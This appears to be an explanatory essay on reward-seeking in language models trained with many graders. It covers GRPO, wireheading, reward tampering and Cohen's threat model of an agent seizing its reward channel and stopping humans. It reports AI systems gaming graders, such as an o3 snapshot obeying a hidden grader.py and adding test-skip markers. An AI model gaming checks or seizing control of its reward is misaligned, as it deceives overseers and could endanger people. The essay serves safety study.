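# Many graders or one reward channel: could language models learn to satisfy whatever grader is present?

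## How is a language model graded during training?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. Developers apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, after those models have learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Researchers in AI safety have long worried that a system trained by scores might pursue the score instead of the work the score was meant to measure. Early versions of this worry involved an agent with one lasting source of reward, which the agent could seize. Language models instead practice on a great many tasks, each with its own means of scoring, such as software tests, an answer key, or a second language model that marks the work against written criteria.

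Such a model may learn many separate skills and tricks, each tied to a particular kind of task, or it may acquire a general drive to satisfy whatever grader is present, including graders it has never encountered. Which of these happens is an open question. Answering it requires knowing how training uses the scores and how much of the training process the model can observe.

### From prompt to weight update

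In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy, which is a rule that turns an input into a distribution over outputs. For a language model, the input is the text so far, and the output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An episode is one attempt at a task and includes all the actions that share a score. It can be a single answer to a math problem or a long series of commands and file edits by a coding agent. An environment is a family of tasks, along with their tools, inputs and scoring method. The grader is whatever turns an episode into a score.

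One environment in *RESYN* (2026), by Andre He, Nathaniel Weir and colleagues, is small enough to follow by hand. Its code fills a square grid with random whole numbers from 1 to 9, writes the grid into a question, and checks the reply. The question asks for the lowest total cost of a path from the top left corner to the bottom right, with moves only to the right or down. One such grid looks like this:

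```
2 7 3 1
5 1 8 4
3 6 2 9
1 4 7 2
```

A round of training starts when the training program draws this question from its pool. The policy then writes several answers, which differ because the program picks each token at random according to the policy's probabilities. Suppose that in one answer the policy always moves to whichever of the two neighboring squares has the smaller number, follows the path 2, 5, 1, 6, 2, 7, 2, and reports 25. In another, it compares whole paths, finds that the route down the left edge and along the bottom adds up to 24, and reports that. The grader extracts the number between two answer tags, computes the minimum total with a standard algorithm, and returns 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise. The minimum here is 24, so the second answer scores 1 and the first scores 0.

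The working doesn't affect the score here, so an attempt that reached 24 by a lucky guess would also score 1. The format does, because He and colleagues multiplied the answer score by a second score, also 1 or 0, for using the required tags, so a correct answer outside those tags scored 0.

Last, the training algorithm changes the policy's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior. This makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable in that context and the tokens of the worse attempts less probable. He and colleagues ran 400 such updates on a model with about seven billion weights.

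### Four kinds of grader

Exact-answer checkers suit tasks with one right answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly released language models, describes one for mathematics. A short program puts the model's final answer into a standard form, uses an algebra library to compare it with a reference answer, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

For code, the same project ran each submitted program on a suite of test cases. The developers tried two scoring rules, one based on the share of tests passed and the other all or nothing. A program that passes nine out of ten tests gets 0.9 under the first rule and 0 under the second, so only the first rewards partial progress.

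Neither method helps much when quality is a matter of judgment, such as the tone of a reply or the usefulness of a summary. The established solution is a learned reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual steps: developers collect data on which responses people prefer, train a reward model on those preferences, then sample responses from the language model being trained and rate them with the reward model. The rating is a single number with no explanation. Some developers use a language model instead of people to judge responses. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes an earlier model in the Olmo series, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o rated responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, and that the developers trained reward models on the preference data. Lambert calls the reward model's signal a proxy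 at best and warns that training can optimize it too far.

A rubric judge is a language model that scores an output against written criteria. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a project that trains agents to write research reports, the judge receives the question, the report and a single criterion, and returns a whole number from 0 to 4, which the program divides by 4. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule for combining such scores, which is to multiply each one by a weight and add up the results. If three criteria have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a report earns 4, 2 and 0 on them, its total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65.

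Developers now combine these methods. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a large Chinese model, rule-based checkers and test cases are usually enough for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the DeepSeek team replaced its scalar reward models with a rubric-guided judge. The policy itself acts as this judge, and the team trains its judging and answering together. The same weights therefore hold what the model has learned about both doing tasks and grading them.

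### How scores become weight changes

With graders this different, a raw score means little by itself. An 80 may be excellent from one grader and poor from another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) set out a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), that compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same prompt. It samples a group of attempts, scores them all, and gives attempt *i* a group-relative advantage:

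Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores. A positive advantage makes the attempt's tokens more probable and a negative one makes them less probable, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

Take four attempts with scores 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every score lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Now take scores of 70, 80, 90 and 100 from a grader that marks out of a hundred. The mean is 85. The deviations from it are −15, −5, +5 and +15, their squares average 125, and the square root of 125 is about 11.18. Dividing gives roughly −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. (These figures average the squares over all four attempts, as *Dr. MAS* (2026) does. Dividing their sum by three instead would make every advantage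 a little smaller in the same proportion.)

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages | With the mean subtracted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 |
| 70, 80, 90, 100 | 85 | 11.18 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −15, −5, +5, +15 |
| 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.011 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −0.015, −0.005, +0.005, +0.015 |

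Adding a constant to every score moves the mean by the same amount, and multiplying every score by ten multiplies the standard deviation by ten, so neither changes the advantages. An attempt counts as a success or a failure depending on how the other attempts in its group scored, whether its own score is 70 or 0.10. This makes it easier for very different graders to share one training run. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a document-parsing model trained this way. A router sends each attempt to the scoring function for its task, and normalization within the group keeps the advantages comparable across tasks.

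Some methods subtract the mean score but don't divide by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that the division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. If one attempt in eight succeeds, subtracting the mean gives that attempt +0.875, and dividing by the small standard deviation triples this to about +2.65. If four in eight succeed, the division only doubles +0.5 to +1. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division, as does *Olmo 3*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, shows that comparing each attempt with the average of the others is equivalent up to a constant factor. Without the division, adding the same amount to every score still has no effect, but changing the scale of the scores does. In the table's last column, the best attempt marked out of a hundred gets thirty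 times the push of a success marked 1 or 0, so developers who skip the division have reason to put their graders on a common scale first.

Under either formula, the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all score the same, because every score equals the mean. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for right-or-wrong tasks, the standard deviation of a group's scores is exactly the size of the training update. It is largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail. The DAPO method and *Olmo 3* both discard groups with identical scores.

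The policy thus learns only from differences among its own attempts. Liu and colleagues point out that training cannot improve a model that never produces a correct answer, since there is no success to reinforce. The same should hold for cheating, because training cannot strengthen an exploit until some attempt happens to use it and outscores the rest of its group.

### What the policy can observe

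The policy's input normally includes none of these numbers while it generates text. Liu and colleagues describe text generation as a series of states, each consisting of the question and the tokens produced so far, and the policy chooses the next token based only on the current state. The grader usually produces its score only after the last token, and the score goes to the training algorithm. When the next episode begins, the policy's weights have changed slightly, but its input contains no record of the previous episode or its score. A designer could feed scores back to the policy as text, but ordinary training does not do this.

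In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Sam Ringer concludes that reinforcement learning works by selection, not by incentive. Ringer compares it to breeding from the dogs that happen to sit. People often compare it to giving a dog a biscuit for sitting, but that comparison doesn't fit because the model isn't given anything. Ringer adds that a model will not learn the goal "get more reward", because it never sees the reward.

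That last step claims more than the mechanics support. A policy cannot react to a score it does not receive, but it can hold beliefs about scoring and act on them. Its original training text may well have described how developers train and test models. A prompt may state which answer format earns credit, and a coding agent may be able to run some of the tests and read the results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) includes a hand-picked transcript in which a training snapshot of OpenAI's o3 model had a hidden file named grader.py in its workspace. The model added unrelated string-handling to its code because the file checked for it. So the model has to infer what earns a high score, and sometimes it has good evidence. Ringer allows for something close to this, granting that training would favor a model whose internal goal correlates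 strongly with the score an overseer would give.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces it to two overlapping causes. One is a flawed scoring rule. For example, Højmark and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which an agent circled endlessly and crashed into targets for points instead of finishing the race. The other is a loophole in the environment, such as test files the agent can edit.

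A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it chooses actions based on what it believes the grader rewards, whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the setting, so the same model may reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but follow simpler habits in ordinary chat.

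Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in the shorter post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. Their example of hacking without seeking is a model that always adds a skip marker to difficult tests so that the testing tool skips them. The training loop can produce this habit even if the model doesn't reason about it or know that a grader exists. Some attempts happen to include the marker and score higher than the rest of their group, so training makes the marker more probable.

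In the opposite case, a model might consider how its program will be checked, decide that the tests are probably thorough, and therefore write a correct program. It would be seeking reward and still doing honest work. A real transcript in the fuller paper comes close to this. When asked whose preferences to follow, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The problem appears when reward and honest work conflict. A late snapshot from the o3 run was asked for a random odd number alongside a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. It reasoned that the output should be even and returned 4.

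The training algorithm cannot directly distinguish these models. Two attempts with equal scores in the same group get equal advantages, whatever thinking produced them. The basic scheme in *DeepSeekMath* also gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, so if an attempt speculates about the checker and then solves the problem, training reinforces the speculation along with the solution. But training does not systematically favor thinking about the grader over simply doing the task unless that thinking raises the score.

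## Why did the classic argument rely on one lasting reward channel?

In the classic arguments about systems that pursue their score, the agent receives a reward at every step as one of its inputs, whereas a language model normally receives no score while it works. The agent chooses actions to make its total reward as large as possible. If it gains control of the reward channel, the path by which the reward arrives, it can get a high total without doing the work. Researchers call this wireheading. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) traces the name to rats that neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centers.

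### Agents that can rewrite their own inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what a very capable agent would do if it could edit what it sees. They based their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximizing agent. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how the world works and gives out reward, and treats simpler ones as more likely. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it to study what the best possible agent would do.

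Ring and Orseau compared four agents that each try to maximize something different. They gave each agent a "delusion box", which sits between the world and the agent's senses. The box runs any program the agent writes for it, and that program can replace any observation before the agent receives it.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, so it programs the box to output 1 forever. It does not need to be certain that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to having a box, and let *r* be the average reward it expects in that case if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P* × 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1, which generously assumes that a world without a box would pay full reward. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

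*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

The threshold is about 0.67 if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and about 0.91 if it earns 0.9. Hibbard points out that the agent can bring *P* arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring.

The goal-seeking agent gets its utility when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and it prefers to get there quickly, so it programs the box to display the shortest series of observations that would count as success. The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation, so it has the box produce something predictable. Both agents stop observing the world, while the reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only the reward and still observes everything else.

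Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers intended. It looks for observations it could not have predicted, and a box running the agent's own program gives it little new information. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that this depends on conditions such as the box being unable to generate random observations.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that makes the box output 0. The original agent gets full reward while its code stays intact and none afterward, so maximizing reward is the same as surviving. They present these results as informal arguments, not complete proofs. *Delusion Box*, a wiki entry on the idea, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an earlier argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

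### Changing the reward function or deceiving it

The delusion box combines several ways of interfering with a reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates them using causal influence diagrams, which show actions, states of the world and rewards as nodes, with arrows for causal influence. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. It can have such a reason to interfere with a part of the world only if a path of arrows runs from its actions through that part to its reward, and even then it may not.

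Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, at +1 each, and no rocks, at −1 each, but the reward function they installed reverses these values. The agent can get it corrected only by walking over the square where the user stands. Two other squares flip the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The best plan for a standard reinforcement-learning agent is to set both values to +1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it then receives 3 points per step, while the intended function would give it −1.

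Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering. In a variant of the grid, the reward function stays correct, but the agent can add fake diamonds to its observations, much like taping pictures to a camera lens. The agent then gets full reward for diamonds that aren't there. They call this input tampering.

In their diagrams, an action can change the reward function only for later steps, because the current one is already in place when the agent acts. Tampering can therefore increase the agent's reward only if the altered function computes later rewards. Everitt and colleagues model an agent that learns while it is deployed, in the same environment that computes its rewards. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to training with separate phases of data collection and learning, but they did not work out the details.

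### The box and the camera

In their 2022 paper *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne asked how an agent would come to care about the reward channel. Cohen goes through the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

The thought experiment begins by giving the designers a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is and is always right. This removes the usual explanation for bad behavior, that someone chose the wrong thing to measure. But the number still has to reach the agent, so a camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

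The agent has to learn what its reward depends on. The reward might equal the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model, or the number the camera sees, which he calls the proximal model. Nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, so the two numbers have always matched. Every reward the agent has received therefore fits both models equally well, and more experience of the same kind can't distinguish them.

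An experiment can distinguish the box hypothesis from the camera hypothesis. Suppose the box shows 0.6, and the agent covers that number with a piece of paper that reads 0.9. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, and the camera hypothesis predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9 because its reward comes through the camera.

One interviewer asked whether designers could prevent this by putting a piece of paper in front of the camera a few times during training. Cohen imagined a button that the designers would press to mark those rewards as false. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer hypothesis that also fits all the data, namely that reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thinks such measures might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it, and would like people to investigate this.

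The value of a test depends on how many steps the agent has left in which to use the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent earns 0.6 per step for honest work, gives up one step's reward to run a test, and assigns the camera hypothesis a probability of 1 in 100. If that hypothesis is right, controlling the camera would raise its reward to 1, a gain of 0.4 per step. Ignoring any reward lost in gaining control, the test has an expected benefit of 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 for each later step, so it is worth making if more than 150 steps remain. Cohen's example of a pointless test has odds of a billion to one and only five rewards remaining. With the same gain per step, the expected benefit of that test would be about two billionths of a point.

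Once the agent concludes that its reward depends on what the camera sees, its best plan is to make sure the camera always sees a 1. Holding up a piece of paper would work for a while, but people would notice and switch the agent off, so the plan has to include stopping them. The agent would also have reason to reduce any remaining threat to the camera. Cohen suggests that it might build defenses against comets. Cutting the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million still raises its expected total, and its objective doesn't penalize the energy spent. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's summary of the paper, describes the outcome as a competition for energy that would leave people none for growing food. In an article carried by The Decoder, Cohen and his coauthors conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent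 of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

This conclusion rests on six assumptions. Cohen is open about where most of them could fail.

| Assumption | Where it could fail, according to Cohen |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | Some narrow tasks, which a policy can do well without working out what its goal is |
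| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents that someone deliberately designs to plan differently |
| It does not start out thinking the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis | Chess, where "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a story about a computer on planet Earth |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
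| Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, if it counts only the rewards it gets before the door opens |
| It can probably beat less capable opponents in a contest that it is possible to win | Cohen offers no exception |

### What the argument needs from the channel

Most of these assumptions are about the agent or its opportunities. The thought experiments also rest on four easily missed premises about the channel and the agent's relationship to it. Together, these premises make a single lasting channel worth seizing.

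In the classic argument, the agent observes its reward. Ring and Orseau make the reward part of each observation, and Cohen's agent learns the result of its experiment, holding up a piece of paper, by seeing what reward it gets. An agent that never saw its reward could still form beliefs about scoring from other evidence, but it would learn nothing from this experiment. Cohen grants that an agent may no longer see its reward after deployment, and may then be unable to correct a wrong guess about its goal. Cohen also expects such agents to be of limited use in some settings.

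In the classic argument, the same mechanism delivers the reward throughout, so the agent can use what it learned from yesterday's experiment with the camera to get reward tomorrow. The tasks can vary as long as their scores arrive by the same route. Cohen illustrates the need for hypotheses about reward with an agent that plays a series of video games, fifty rounds of each, and has to work out what it should be doing in each new game. The games change, but information about success still comes in through the agent's observations, which the agent can interfere with.

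The argument assumes that the agent plans for reward far into the future, though not every version needs this assumption. Ring and Orseau's box takes no effort to use and works immediately, so even an agent that looked only one step ahead would want to use it. Planning far ahead matters when gaining control takes time, effort or risk, as taking over the world surely would. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent that counted only the next hour's reward would attempt a takeover, but warns that it might try to stop the clock from ever signaling that the hour was over.

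An agent that takes control of a lasting reward channel keeps benefiting on later tasks. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes this in a formal model. A single "rewire" action fixes every future reward at a value higher than any genuine one, so the best policy is to take that action whenever it is available. If designers replaced the channel after every task, the gain would stop at the end of the task. In the example with invented figures, a channel that lasts only ten steps reduces the expected benefit of the test to 0.04, well below the 0.6 the agent loses by running it.

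That last calculation assumes that the agent starts from scratch with each new channel. But an agent that has once found that its reward follows the number it receives could expect the same of the next channel and skip the test, though it would still have to gain control of the new channel. Short-lived channels therefore weaken the agent's reason to seize any particular channel much more than its reason to think about how each one works. Whether any of the four premises holds for language models depends on how their graders are built and what those graders share.

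### Agents that do not maximize received reward

One reply accepts the argument for agents that maximize received reward and proposes building agents that maximize something else. In Hibbard's design, the agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes its utility from the state of that model. Hibbard's own dogs are the example. They are out of sight, but Hibbard believes they are resting in the kitchen and so judges them reasonably happy. Someone who cares about the dogs has a reason to avoid delusions about them, because false beliefs would make it harder to look after them.

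The designer has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model, and the agent fails if nothing in the model matches that description. Hibbard supports the approach with two worked examples, not a general proof. One objection is that the approach requires an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers that agents with inaccurate models will fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

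Everitt and colleagues examine several other designs. In one, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent judges its plans by its current reward function instead of whatever function will be in place later, so it gains nothing by installing one that gives higher rewards. This design can fail in a different way in the grid of rocks and diamonds. If the agent takes into account that a new function would change its later choices, it avoids the user, keeps its faulty function and collects rocks. If it plans as though its current function will govern all its later choices, it doesn't avoid the user or touch the squares that flip the values, and it collects diamonds as intended.

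Another approach treats reward as evidence about a true utility function that the agent does not know. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the inner reward, before any interference, from the reward the agent observes. If the agent fixes its observed reward at 1, that reward no longer gives any information about the inner reward. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, an agent that tries to learn the intended reward function from people has no reason to corrupt their feedback, only to make it more informative. But someone has to specify how feedback relates to what people want, and a mistake there could lead the agent to ignore a valid correction. Seeking more information could also cause harm, as in their example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

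Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, cite the argument by Cohen and colleagues as one reason to look beyond reward. They extend AIXI to agents that maximize any continuous utility function over the whole history of actions and observations, and prove that an optimal policy exists. Not all of these goals are safe. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, for example, had no reward signal but still used the delusion box, because its goal was about what it saw. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, a reward function over histories can avoid input tampering by rewarding only that behavior. They add that a designer who knew the right behavior could usually program it directly.

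These replies are mostly about what an optimal agent would do, but actual training produces agents that fall short of that. Alex Turner objects that a trained agent need not aim at reward. Cohen replies that a system is unlikely to beat every person at maximizing reward without trying to. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports a small experiment in which falling short of the optimum made wireheading more common. The agents were trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and received extra reward, with a provable upper limit, for relieving an internal need. Solving the task was optimal in every setting checked, but in both tasks the agents finished their episodes with the need relieved and the task unsolved. They did worse with a signal they could satisfy for themselves than with no signal, and a modest penalty for resetting it got them back to solving the task.

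## How varied are the graders, and what do they still share?

Language models are now trained with many graders, whereas the classic argument assumes a single reward channel. Developers build thousands of training environments. Technical reports on openly released models show how much the graders vary and how much of the systems behind them stays the same.

### How many environments, and how many kinds of grader?

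*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) lists the tasks used for a 106-billion-parameter model from Prime Intellect. The datasets held 21,200 math problems, 8,600 programming challenges, 29,300 science questions, 11,600 logic problems from 29 kinds of puzzle and game, and 2,200 web-research questions, as well as bugs to fix in real software projects. For a programming challenge, the grader runs up to 15 test cases. For math, a rule-based checker grades each answer, and a small judge model rechecks those marked wrong because the checker rejects some correct ones. Prime Intellect also hosts a public registry of more than 500 environments, and the model used only a small part of it.

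Other developers report larger numbers in particular domains. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 24,667 coding-agent tasks. It also describes an automatic system that built 1,827 environments for general agent work, with tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports more than 100,000 code tasks.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) shows what goes into a single weight update. The training program draws 1,568 prompts and has the model attempt each one 16 times, which makes about 25,000 attempts. Coding accounts for 68 percent of the tasks, visual design for 13, general tool use for 12, cybersecurity for 4, and following information in the context for 3. The graders have little in common on the surface:

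- Most coding tasks come with software tests.
- Office-style tasks come with a checklist of yes-or-no items. Code checks some of them, such as values in a database, and a language model checks the rest.
- In cybersecurity tasks, the agent must construct an input that triggers a particular bug. The grader accepts the input only if the program crashes in the right place and in the right way.
- For open-ended web design, a judge compares the finished pages from the same group of attempts. For tasks that copy an existing image, a program measures how closely the pixels match.

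These counts are hard to compare because the line between an environment and a task is fuzzy, according to Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people who build or use training environments for the research group Epoch AI. One simulated spreadsheet application might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains just one. The counts also overstate the variety of grading, since a hundred thousand coding tasks that all end with a test suite expose the policy to only one kind of grader.

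There are far fewer distinct kinds of grader. *Motif 3* (2026), a paper on a 314-billion-parameter model, groups its graders into 13 domains and combines those domains into six training runs, each producing a specialist.

| Specialist | What determines the score |
|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | A check of the final result gives 1 or 0 |
| Professional documents | A judge compares the document with a reference in both orders and gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss |
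| Long texts | A judge gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partial one, 0.333 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong one |
| Mathematics | An algebra checker decides where it can, and a judge decides the rest, such as proofs |
| Code and science | Test cases and scientific software decide where they can, and a judge decides the rest |
| Korean chat | A strict checklist gives 0 to any failure, and the length of a passing answer sets its score at 0.5, 1 or 1.5 |

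One grader can therefore reward an act that another penalizes. The long-text judge gives a third of a point for declining to answer, but the chat checklist lists failing to answer as a fault.

The companies behind the strongest closed models disclose far less. Barber and Denain describe the market for environments as largely hidden, and some founders who sell to the labs don't know how their customers use the product. According to the interviews, math and coding came first, and demand is growing for simulated office software, such as copies of Slack or Excel. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. The news outlet The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on environments over the following year. At those prices, a billion dollars would buy between half a million and five million tasks if none of it went to the simulated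 applications. This rough estimate leaves out everything the labs build in-house.

### Separate specialists and merged models

A finished model may have learned from dozens of graders in a single run, in several stages, or only indirectly. Developers disagree about which approach is best.

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a single reinforcement-learning run across environments for math, science, competitive coding, software engineering, search, chat and more. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), mixing the environments means that every update draws on all of them, and it helps prevent the model from getting worse at individual tasks. Nvidia still trained the Super model on software engineering in a separate, later stage, because attempts at those tasks take much longer to generate, and finished with training on human feedback.

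Motif's developers kept the domains apart. Their graders differ greatly in speed and in how widely the scores spread, and the developers argue that mixing unrelated rewards links failures that would otherwise stay separate. So they trained six specialists by reinforcement learning and a seventh, for software engineering, by imitation of successful attempts. They then merged all seven into one model using multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

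In this method, the model that will become the final product, called the student, writes its own attempt at a task. The program sends the attempt to the specialist for that domain, called the teacher, which calculates how probable it would have made each token the student chose. The learning signal for a token is

d = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gave it 0.25, the signal is log 2, or about +0.69, and the update makes the token more probable. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student gave it 0.4, the signal is about −1.39, and the update makes it less probable. Motif's developers switched off environment grading for this stage, so no test or judge checks the answer. An attempt that would fail every test still gets positive signals on tokens the teacher rates as more probable than the student did.

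*DeepSeek-V4* reports the same change at larger scale. The developers entirely replaced its predecessor's mixed reinforcement-learning stage with distillation from more than ten specialists. They compare the probabilities of every possible next token, not just the one the student wrote, because this makes the updates more stable.

Several other developers have adopted the approach. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites four reports on frontier models that merge specialists this way, including DeepSeek's and Nvidia's. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes two rounds, with the second using new teachers that start from the result of the first. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the Super model learns from four specialists after its own reinforcement learning. For tasks that no specialist covers, a frozen copy of the student's starting point serves as the teacher to keep the student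 stable. The smaller Lightning model is trained without distillation. INTELLECT-3 went straight from supervised training to reinforcement learning on a mixture of environments, and the main run in *MiMo-V2.6* also trains on all its domains together.

Motif's student starts from a model that had no reinforcement learning and then learns only from its teachers' probabilities. If the method works as described, no grader's score directly changed the final model's weights. Each specialist faced only a narrow set of graders. The number of graders behind a model such as Motif 3 is therefore a poor guide to how many graders any single policy had to satisfy. The number per policy matters for how a general drive might form, because it affects whether one policy would benefit from a general approach to grading.

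Distillation can still pass on what the specialists learned. If the coding specialist tends to speculate about hidden tests before it writes a program, it will give high probability to tokens that begin such speculation, and the student will learn to produce them on coding tasks. The student might keep each habit it learns this way within the domain it came from, or it might apply one in other domains, since all of them end up in the same weights.

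### What the graders share

The training software is much more uniform than the graders. In the system that trained INTELLECT-3, every environment is a module with the same parts: a set of tasks, a procedure for running an attempt, and one or more scoring functions. A scoring function receives the prompt, the model's output, any reference answer and a record of what happened, and returns a number. The software combines these numbers into one weighted score. Another component joins several environments into one, using a label on each task to select the right scoring function. The rest of the system can then train on a Sudoku puzzle and a software repair without any code that distinguishes them, and the trainer turns scores into weight updates in the same way for both.

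The places where agents work are uniform too. DeepSeek built one programming interface for four kinds of sandbox, the isolated environments where agents run code. The sandboxes range from a simple function call to a complete virtual machine, and switching between them requires changing one parameter.

Different companies also share some grading tools and tasks. Motif's developers built their reinforcement learning on Nvidia's open software and used Nvidia's library for their graders and interactive environments. Motif 3 and INTELLECT-3 both use the same open-source program, math-verify, to check math answers. Vendors also sell environments to several labs. Barber and Denain heard from two founders that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, so buyers have a good reason to accept tasks their competitors also have. Coding tasks from different developers tend to use the same kind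 of final check, in which some tests must go from failing to passing and others must keep passing.

Judge models are perhaps the most important shared part, because their preferences can carry from task to task. *MiMo-V2.6* uses a version of MiMo from before reinforcement learning to grade general office tasks. The policy starts reinforcement learning from that same stage of training, so it may share many of the judge's preferences early in the run. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model both to extract facts from an answer so that a program can check them and to judge the criteria that no program can check. To prevent shortcuts, the model doesn't see the original image in either role, and it doesn't see the correct value while it extracts.

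A single judge can also work in quite different settings. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a judge called Gandalf and tested it on investment-banking and personal-productivity tasks. Its score for identifying unmet criteria, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.864 on the banking tasks and 0.955 on the productivity tasks. These tests measured grading accuracy on finished work, so they don't show how accurate Gandalf would remain if a policy trained on its verdicts for thousands of steps.

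Some evidence suggests that different judges make the same kinds of mistake. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, with answers scored by either a weak or a strong judge. They collected 53,447 cases in which the judge credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the proportions of the three error types were nearly the same for both judges. Overall, the answer met only part of the criterion in 36.0 percent of cases, the judge credited something the answer left unstated in 34.6 percent, and it accepted something merely related to the criterion in 29.4 percent.

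Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of basic limits in rubric grading rather than blind spots in one model. Their evidence is suggestive but narrow, because OpenAI made both judges and another OpenAI model wrote the descriptions that the researchers sorted into categories. Still, if the pattern holds more widely, a policy could learn one strategy, such as mentioning every likely topic without making the exact claims required, that also works on many judges it was not trained against.

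### Three possible targets

Talk of a model "pursuing reward" can therefore refer to at least three things.

| Possible target | How long it lasts | What the policy can find out about it | What aiming at it could look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| This episode's grader | One task, or one family of tasks | Often a good deal, from visible tests, stated answer formats or leftover files | Writing code that works only for the tested inputs |
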